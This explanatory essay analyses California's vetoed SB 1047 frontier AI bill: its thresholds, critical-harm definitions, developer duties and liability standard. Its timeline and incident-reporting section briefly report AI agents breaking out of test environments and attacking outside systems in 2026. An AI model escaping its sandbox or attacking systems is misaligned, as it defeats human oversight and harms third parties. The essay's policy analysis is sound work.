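# California's SB 1047 as a test of targeted frontier AI regulation

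## What the bill was and what it was meant to test

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it and gave it the formal title Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have applied mainly to companies that spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train a single AI model. Those companies would have had to take reasonable care that their models did not cause, or help someone cause, disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later.

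Besides placing duties on developers, the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve yearly updates to the definition of a regulated model. It also called for a plan, subject to legislative funding, for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener wanted startups and researchers to use. Most state AI proposals at the time dealt with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation, abuse and discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, distinguished SB 1047 from these because it looked "principally to the development process". Developers would have had to act before training a model and again before releasing it.

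### The basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how a system turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using huge amounts of data until the outputs become useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because that standard changes over time and companies need to know whether a law applies to them, SB 1047 instead regulated "covered models", which it defined by computing power and cost.

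Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill counted a group of linked machines as a "computing cluster" if it could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, the smallest such cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26, and longer in practice because hardware never runs at its theoretical peak. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

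Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually to suit it to a new purpose. It generally takes far less compute than the original training. It can make a model better at reading contracts, for example, but it can also undo the original developer's safeguards.

An open-weight model, often called open source, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model, cut off a user or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies other people download. SB 1047 accounted for this by defining a "full shutdown" to cover only models and copies under the developer's control.

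The bill used "developer" more narrowly than people usually do, to mean whoever carried out the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuned one on a scale large enough to count as making a new covered model. A startup selling an app built on another company's model was not a developer in this sense.

### From introduction to veto, and after

Wiener had outlined the idea in an earlier framework bill, SB 294. It would have required AI laboratories to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any safety risks they found, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 1047 developed that outline into a full bill.

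- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047.
- 20 March to 22 August 2024: legislators amended the text ten times, by the list of versions at LegiScan (2024), a bill-tracking service. Partway through, on 21 May, the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The heaviest changes came in mid-August. As Bustamante (2024) recounts in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener acted on industry advice and removed both a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury.
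- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. These are the recorded totals at FastDemocracy; press releases from Wiener's office on the days of the votes gave 49 to 15 and 29 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed the bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.
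- 2026: AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, and Newsom ordered work on measures that included parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine between May and August, although the August amendments had made the bill milder.

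### The question

SB 1047 drew attention far beyond California because people on both sides treated it as a test of targeted regulation, meaning a rule that binds a few developers, addresses a few extreme harms and leaves other technology alone. Defenders of this approach think that a legislature can write such a rule and that the rule will stay within its bounds. Critics expect a general slowdown in technological progress, whatever the drafters intended. After the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said on the Lawfare podcast that the bill had become "a litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community.

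Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the defenders' view most plainly. "Judicious, narrowly-targeted regulation can allow us to get the best of both worlds," it wrote after the veto in *The case for targeted regulation*, meaning the benefits of AI with less of the danger. It called a burden of zero unrealistic and aimed to cut catastrophic risk by a large amount while keeping the compliance burden small. It also argued that a legislature that waited might end up with "knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress and failed to prevent disasters. On that view, passing a careful law early partly protects against a general slowdown. Senator Scott Wiener had promoted the bill on similar grounds from the start. His office's 2024 announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, assigned the duties to a "handful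 of extremely large AI developers" and promised no new obligations for startups or for businesses that buy AI products.

Many of the critics were dynamists, who hold that open-ended experimentation serves people better than controlling technology in advance, or accelerationists, who want faster technological progress as a matter of principle. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made the dynamist case clearly the week the bill was introduced. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the rules would "substantially slow down development of AI" and cut off many of the ways innovation happens. Ball was writing about the first draft, which was considerably harsher than the text that reached Newsom, so his verdict does not fully apply to the final bill.

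Critics thought a narrow rule could lead to a general slowdown in several ways. The rule may spread, because a regulator, once created, has reasons to look for more to regulate. It may chill lawful work, because developers who cannot tell where their liability begins will stop well short of the line. A critic writing in Techdirt's *SB 1047* expected most developers to be "constantly worried about potential legal and regulatory risks". Or it may entrench the largest firms. Ball argued that a rule for big companies alone falls on those that can best afford it, which are also the most able to capture a regulator by bending its decisions to their own advantage.

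The underlying disagreement is about general-purpose technology. In an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), Ball objected that nobody can easily guarantee that a general-purpose tool will be used harmlessly. In his newsletter, he made the comparison with laptops. Apple cannot promise that a MacBook it has not yet built will never be used in a serious crime, since every cybercrime requires a computer. If he is right, a rule against one extreme misuse in practice regulates everything the tool can do.

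Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A single consumer product can write code, summarise documents and, in principle, assist in a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that legislators therefore cannot list every dangerous use and would do better to regulate the properties of the underlying model, such as its safety measures. The underlying model is also the easiest thing to track, because training it takes a great deal of money and scarce chips.

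Ball's comparison is strong against a law that requires a guarantee, as the first draft nearly did. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, which requires only what a sensible developer would do about foreseeable harm. Laptop makers, like everyone else in California, already owe ordinary care under the state's Civil Code, and that duty has not stopped them from selling computers. Uncertainty remains a valid objection, because nobody knew in 2024 what reasonable care would mean for a technology whose makers could not fully predict its abilities.

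Because SB 1047 was vetoed and never took effect, no one can measure how it would have affected investment or research. Any assessment of it has to rely on the bill's text, how well the predictions made in 2024 have held up, how SB 53 has worked, and the incidents of 2026.

### Four ways of being narrow

People who disagree about whether a bill is narrow may be thinking of different things. A bill can be narrow in whom it covers, which harms it counts, what it requires, or when it lets the state act.

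SB 1047 looks narrowest in whom it covered. Its compute and cost thresholds would have limited the main duties to developers at the very top of the industry, and in February 2024 Wiener's office said that no existing system met the threshold. But the bill would also have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of each customer who used enough capacity to train a covered model, whether or not the customer meant to train one. It would also have protected whistleblowers at covered developers who warned about any dangerous AI model, including models too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

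The harms were few and extreme. The bill called them critical harms and named three kinds:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

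The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But its list of covered harms ended with "other grave harms" to public safety of comparable severity, and it did not limit these to particular types.

Requirements in AI regulation can range from publishing a document, to a duty of care, to a licence or an outright ban. SB 1047 was somewhere in the middle. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to train a model, but their obligations would have begun before training and lasted as long as the model was in use, with an outside audit every year.

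Timing is the easiest of the four to overlook. A state can intervene before harm occurs or punish it afterward, and SB 1047 did some of both. Its penalties that rose with training cost applied only to violations that caused death, injury or loss of property, or that put public safety in imminent danger. The attorney general could also ask a court for an order against a violation that had not yet hurt anybody.

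These four properties vary independently. A ban on one pesticide applies to every farmer in the state but requires only one thing of them, whereas a licence for a nuclear plant applies to a single operator and governs nearly everything it does. The amendments to SB 1047 also show this independence. The version of 20 March, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, however cheaply its developer had trained it. Ball thought similar language in the first draft would catch startups, which were getting ever more performance out of small models. The March version also required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. By late August both provisions were gone, so the bill covered fewer developers and required less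 of them, though its list of harms had hardly changed.

The same distinctions show how two seemingly contradictory criticisms in the veto can both be true. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, faulted the bill for regulating only the largest models and for imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of those models. Wiener replied, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that by this account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The bill covered few models, but its duties applied to everything those models did, from planning a cyberattack to correcting spelling.

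A drafter also can't satisfy everyone by making a bill narrower in every respect. Exempting all but the biggest companies spares startups the paperwork but leaves the regulator dealing only with the firms that Ball thought most likely to capture it. A closed list of harms would have told developers exactly what to guard against, but it would have missed any disaster the legislature had not foreseen. The clause on "other grave harms" covered that gap but removed some of the certainty that the rest of the list provided.

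## Which models were covered: the limits on computing power and cost

In the text that reached Newsom, a model was covered only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The bill's main duties did not apply to a model that exceeded only one of these limits.

To calculate the cost of training, a developer had to value its computing at the average market price of cloud computing (rented machines) when training began. A company that owned its data centres therefore could not avoid coverage by citing its lower internal costs, and a fall in prices during training made no difference. The bill accepted the developer's own figure if it was reasonable. Salaries did not count towards the cost, but the definition left open whether failed training runs did. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model on a very large scale could also be covered.

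### How the definition changed

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), contained no dollar limit. Like the March version, it also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to match a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. A model that fell short on a particular benchmark was still covered if it had "otherwise similar general capability".

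The version of 16 April dropped that last clause and changed the performance test to whether a model would perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This tightened the definition for 2024. But as training methods improved, smaller and cheaper training runs would have reached the 2024 standard each year, and the bill would have spread to smaller companies without a further vote.

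Supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, already put the cost of covered models at over $100 million while the similar-capability clause was still in the text. That was a fair estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations, but it did not exempt a company that reached the same performance for less. By 18 June the bill no longer contained the similar-capability clause, and the $100 million figure was part of the definition of a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in its analysis that the figure "cannot be altered except by future legislative action".

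### Who could change the limits

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute limit every year, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, the Speaker of the Assembly two and the Senate Rules Committee two. No member could have held a financial interest in a company under the board's authority. The agency would have had to set the limit to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, considering how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If the agency missed its deadline, the limit would have stayed at 10^26 operations.

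The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost limit, which would have risen each year with California's consumer prices. It could have exempted models by raising the compute limit, but lowering that limit would have added only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Even with the compute limit at zero, a startup that spent $20 million on training a model from scratch would have been exempt. For critics who expected a new regulator to keep finding more to regulate, this was the strongest reassurance in the bill, because it did not depend on the regulator's restraint.

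### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on how many operations it needs, how fast the chips work and what an hour of chip time costs:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip of the kind that leading developers used in 2024 could sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. Performing 10^26 operations would take one such chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or roughly 70 million hours, which is equivalent to about 32,000 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $140 million.

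At that price the dollar limit has no effect, since any model over 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. The two limits coincide at about $1.43 per chip-hour, when the 70 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Below that price, the dollar limit determines which models are covered. At $1 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $70 million, and a developer could use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 before the bill applied.

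Better chips have the same effect as cheaper chip-hours. Suppose a newer chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The hourly price is higher, but 10^26 operations take only 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million, so the model is exempt. Developers have also moved to lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip perform more operations a second. The bill counted all operations equally, whatever their precision.

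Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a public database kept by a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4.4 a year and spending on the largest models by a factor of 2.4. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that a dollar buys about 1.8 times as much training each year, though this is rough because the two rates describe somewhat different sets of models. If that rate held, $100 million would have bought about 7 × 10^25 operations in 2024 and about 4 × 10^26 in 2027. The compute limit would have stopped mattering within a year unless the agency raised it well above 10^26, and the bill would in practice have covered anyone who spent $100 million on a training run.

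As hardware improved, a model of any given size would have become easier to build without being covered by the law. The biggest developers would still have been covered, because their spending was rising far faster than inflation.

### Which models were over the limits

No publicly known model released in 2024 appears to have met the definition. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its records above 10^26 operations. The largest 2024 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both are estimated at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost some $53 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An earlier Epoch AI forecast that the top models would pass 10^26 during 2024 was off by about two months. The Assembly committee was therefore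 right, in June 2024, to describe the covered models as "not yet known to exist".

Today's models are harder to classify, because most leading developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026 lists at least three above the 10^26 threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It gives no figure for most of the newest closed models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These probably exceed the threshold too, given how fast spending has grown, but the public data are not enough to confirm it.

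The table below compares some of these models with others that reached similar scores using less computing power. The capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in 2023. The costs for every model are based on the calculation above, at $2 an hour.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Margin of error | Cost at $2 an hour | Capability score |
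|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 times | $5 million | 139.7 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 10 times | $490 million | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 10 times | $530 million | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 30 times | $700 million | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 30 times | $92 million | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10 times | $13.5 million | 149.7 |
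| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | no estimate | – | – | 161.0 |

The estimates for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 have a tenfold margin of error, so the true figure for either model could be a tenth of the estimate, which would put it under the limit. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the limit, and Epoch later raised its estimate above the limit. The same list put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, marked as speculative, but the newer table gives no figure for that model.

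SB 1047 would have relied on developers' own records, which are better than this but not perfect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not always track the exact compute behind a model.

The number of models above the computing threshold will grow. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. The projection overstates what SB 1047 would have covered, since the dollar limit would have exempted the cheaper runs, and a few companies would account for many of the models. Still, the "handful" of developers that Wiener's office promised in 2024 reflected the industry at the time, and the bill's definition did not cap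 their number.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A compute limit uses computing power as a proxy for danger, so it is useful only if the models above it are mostly the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, gave the fullest defence of such limits in 2024 in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute was the best available way to identify models that deserve a regulator's attention, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They thought it should serve as a first filter, followed by testing of the models it catches, and that it could not settle what a developer must then do.

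SB 1047 mostly used compute as a first filter. A model's size determined whether its developer had to assess it, and the assessment then determined what safeguards were reasonable. If such a filter catches a harmless model, a rich company does some unneeded testing and paperwork. Nearly all other developers are exempt. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk", but only two above 10^26.

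Training compute is linked to capability, at least among models of the same generation. When Epoch AI estimated the training compute of language models from their benchmark scores alone, its estimates were within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure on average. It got that result only after excluding older, less efficient models and reasoning models, for which compute is a less reliable guide to capability.

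Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute limits in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker expected limits written into law to fail, and the two years of evidence since have mostly supported Hooker's view.

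Much of the problem with these limits comes from cheaper training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores about ten points higher than Grok 3 with roughly a thirty-sixth of the estimated compute, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not overlap. Even if Epoch AI's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were ten times too low, the model would still fall just under the 10^26 limit. SB 1047 would therefore have regulated Grok 3 but not a clearly more capable model a year later. The agency could not have corrected this in 2027 by lowering the compute limit, because the model's cost of about $13.5 million would also have been far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Only the legislature could change that threshold, a restriction that protected startups from an expanding regulator but would also have prevented the regulator from keeping up with the technology.

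Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, widens the gap. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025, DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to improve small models from Alibaba and Meta. SB 1047's definition did not clearly count the large model's training toward the small model's total.

A developer can also make a model more capable after its initial training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so each answer takes more computation and is usually better. DeepSeek made R1 by training its existing V3 model further. Epoch AI estimates that this raised total training compute by about 6%, from 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 operations, while the capability score rose from 133.0 to 139.7. R1 matched Grok 3, which came out a month later and used about a hundred times as much training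 compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none counts computation at run time. It also cites four ways, listed by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capability from below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using an unusual amount of computation at run time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting run-time computation in any measure of performance. That is sensible but hard to write into a law like SB 1047, whose first duties began before training. Users determine how much computation a model uses at run time, and when they run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer cannot count it.

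Defenders of compute limits have a good reply to part of this. Large developers use the same efficient methods and have more chips to apply them to, so the most capable models should still be among the largest, and new dangers should appear there first. As far as anyone can tell without compute figures, the models at the top of Epoch AI's index fit this pattern. But GPT-5, which led the index for 61 days in 2025, may be an exception. Epoch AI's central estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would put it outside SB 1047, though the estimate is speculative and GPT-5 may well have been above the bill's compute threshold. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals.

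Even if the largest models do gain a new ability first, the others follow quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. A law that covers only the leading models therefore gives the public some warning of a new danger, and a few months in which the developer can restrict access, but it does not keep the ability out of cheaper models. How much that time helps depends on the danger. A few months would be enough to patch much vulnerable software, but far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

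General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to danger, which weakens the evidence on both sides. A model can match Grok 3 across 50 tests and still be worse at the laboratory or hacking skills that a critical harm would require. The scores show that compute has become a poor measure of general ability. It is probably no longer a good measure of dangerous ability either, but the index does not test that.

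### Limits based on revenue or tested capability

A limit on a developer's revenue, which SB 53 later combined with a compute threshold, avoids most of the technical problems. Accountants already measure revenue, and better algorithms do not make the limit obsolete. A revenue limit also exempts small companies more dependably than a compute limit does, because a startup that finds a much better training method stays exempt until its revenue exceeds the limit.

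The weakness of a revenue threshold is that revenue has no direct connection to what a model can do. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt even while training the most powerful model in the world. A large retailer with a modest in-house model would be covered, unless the law also included a test based on the model. Revenue is a good measure of who can afford to comply, though SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold partly served the same purpose, since a company that can spend that much on one training run can pay for an audit.

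A limit based on tested capability comes closest to the law's purpose and would have covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it is also the hardest to administer. A duty that begins before training has to rest on a forecast, which the first draft reflected in the phrase "reasonably be expected". After training, the result depends on which tests the regulator chooses and how much reasoning the model is allowed. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning limits of about 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens (fragments of text), and a statute would have to specify which setting counts. A developer near the limit would also have a reason to make its model score badly. The scores are also imprecise. The uncertainty range for a recent model on Epoch AI's index is about ten points wide, and old scores shift slightly whenever the institute adds benchmarks or models.

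A law that sets a capability limit also has to specify whether the standard changes over time. The April draft fixed it at the performance of a large 2024 model. The nearest real examples are Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, which score 139.1 and 137.6. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2025 flagship, scores 140.9. The April wording could therefore have covered developers of small models like this one, along with many others whose products nobody considers frontier models. Ball's early warning about small, efficient models was right about that draft. The June amendments removed this problem but created the opposite one, because the final definition would not have covered efficient models, however capable they became.

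A law could combine the measures by using a low compute limit to decide which developers must run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities, and the test results to decide which of them have further obligations. This would cover more of the efficient models, but many more developers would have some contact with the state. SB 1047 had the second stage, since covered developers had to assess whether their models could cause critical harm, but its limit for the first stage was so high that no known model would have exceeded it in 2024.

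## What developers had to do and when they could be sued

Under the final text from the California Legislature, a developer whose model exceeded both limits would have had safety duties only for critical harms. How much the bill required of developers therefore depended on how broadly a court would read that term.

### Critical harm

A critical harm was one that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of it, had caused or "materially enabled". An attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to cause mass casualties to qualify, while a cyberattack or a crime by a loosely supervised model could also qualify by causing $500 million in damage.

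A cyberattack counted only if it hit critical infrastructure and the model either carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose failure would badly weaken security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

Harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight would have counted only if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The list of critical harms ended with a catch-all for other grave harms. The damage threshold, set in dollars, would have risen with consumer prices from 2026. The bill did not specify how many victims counted as "mass casualties".

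The bill did not define "materially enabled" either. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the sponsors' reading in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that a developer would not be liable for harm caused by an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, because access to the developer's model would have made no difference.

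SB 1047's February draft had a more explicit test, which counted a harm only if causing it would have been "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this test in June. It pointed out that if a robot went on a stabbing spree, its makers might escape the bill because anyone can pick up a knife. The committee instead excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. In August, Wiener limited the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. Harm from a weapon that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers would therefore still have counted, even though every paper was public.

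The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model added nothing material to the danger. It also excluded harm that had no real connection to the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

Three invented cases show how this would have worked.

Suppose a small group with no scientific training wants to make a nerve agent, and a covered model corrects their mistakes at each stage with advice they could not have found themselves. If they then use the nerve agent to kill several hundred people on an underground train, that is plainly a critical harm.

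Suppose a fraudster uses the same model to write convincing emails and steals $40 million from pensioners. This would not be a "critical harm" under the bill, because nobody dies, the loss is far below $500 million, the target is not critical infrastructure and a person directs the model throughout.

The doubtful case is a skilled ransomware gang that attacks the billing software used by hospitals. The model finds one of the flaws they exploit and fixes errors in their code, which saves them perhaps a month. The hospitals lose $700 million, but nobody can show that the attack killed a patient. A court would have to decide whether billing systems are critical infrastructure, whether fixing code amounts to precise instructions, and whether saving a month is material. If the attack failed those tests, the state could still argue that it was a grave harm of comparable severity. The developer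 would reply that the legislature can't have intended this last category to override its careful limits on cyberattacks. The February test would have favoured the developer, since such a gang would probably have managed without the model.

In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to delete this last category as vague. The legislature kept it. For most misuse of AI, the definition was narrow enough to make clear whether it applied, but large cyberattacks by capable criminals, which are among the more likely disasters, were borderline.

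### Before training

Before training a model, the developer had to set up protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by expert and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to shut down the training run and the copies of the model under its control.

It also had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The bill listed the topics and left most of the content to the developer. The protocol had to set out:

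- protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care if they worked as planned;
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- how the tests allowed for later changes, such as fine-tuning, new tools or the removal of safeguards;
- the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down;
- how the developer could change the protocol.

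The requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. A company could have met this standard by promising to run a named set of tests before release and to delay the release if the model scored above a stated threshold, but not by promising only "thorough testing".

The developer then had to follow its own protocol and put senior staff in charge of compliance. It also had to publish the protocol and could redact only trade secrets, confidential information and details that would endanger the public. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

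The leading developers already did much of this. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) noted that it, Google and OpenAI had adopted similar frameworks. It added that other companies had none or were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. For the leading developers, the main change would have been that the state could enforce their voluntary promises.

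### Before release

After training the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep records that would let others repeat its tests, take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure people could trace the model's actions back to the model. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

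These duties also applied to a company's private use of its own models, which often begins months before customers get access. A company would have had to finish the assessment before using an unreleased model to write its software, because the bill exempted only training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. Applying the duties before release was sensible if the danger is a model acting by itself, since that can happen without any customers.

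Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, the developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

### Each year after release

The developer had to renew that statement every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably enable and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. Through that assessment, the attorney general would have learned of a company's doubts about its own safeguards.

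The developer also had to review its protocol and safeguards every year. From 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor each year and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report had to list any failures to comply. The developer had to publish the report, with the same limited redactions, but did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Some duties did not follow the calendar. A developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an "artificial intelligence safety incident", counting from when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe that one had happened. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

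- a model acted by itself in a way that no user had requested;
- someone stole, leaked, maliciously used or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls on the model failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

An incident could be reportable even if it had harmed nobody, but it had to have demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would have been reportable at once, but an assistant deleting a user's photographs unasked would not have been. If an agent left its test environment, as several did in 2026, the developer would have had to report it only if it met this test, and the bill did not explain what would demonstrate an increased risk.

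In April, the state's chamber of commerce called the reporting duty vague (CalChamber, 2024). The criticism was fair then, because the February draft required developers to report any theft of model weights and any sustained unsafe behaviour, even with no link to critical harm. By June the bill required that link. The deadline stayed at 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days because it thought the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. The bill did not say how much a report had to contain, so a developer could probably have met the deadline with a short notice.

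Employees could report concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. The developer could not stop them from reporting or punish them for it. "Employee" included contractors, company officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The developer also had to offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates on its response to the complaint.

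Operators of large computing clusters had to record who their largest customers were and assess whether each one meant to train a covered model. They had to repeat the assessment each time a customer used the cluster on that scale again, keep their records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Anthropic thought these rules duplicated federal requirements, but the legislature kept them.

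### What reasonable care added to existing law

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury. Developers already owed ordinary care. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, therefore concluded that SB 1047 largely clarified what care meant for frontier models. That is a fair account of the standard, but the bill would also have changed who could enforce it and when. Under SB 1047, a developer that failed to take care would have broken the law even if nobody had been hurt.

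The bill also addressed whether a developer shares the blame when someone else misuses its model. CalChamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use. Anthropic responded in its July letter with the laptop comparison that Ball had used against the bill. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, since the maker has no realistic way to prevent them, but argued that AI is different because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse.

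The existence of a precaution is a good reason for some duty, since a sensible company might be expected to take it. But a precaution that exists may not work well, and users do find ways around a model's refusals. A duty of care allows for such failures because it requires reasonable measures, not success.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive, so a developer could not have defended itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

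Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 federal case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. In a common version, a precaution is due if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

If a test would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 1%, it is worth up to $5 million. A developer that skipped the test would look careless if it cost $1 million, but not if it cost $50 million. If the test cut the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would be worth $50,000, and skipping it at $1 million would be reasonable. The formula was not in the bill, and nobody can yet measure such probabilities for a new model. Developers could learn from the four factors what a court would consider, but not how much safety was enough, so the dynamists' complaint about uncertainty still applied after the amendments.

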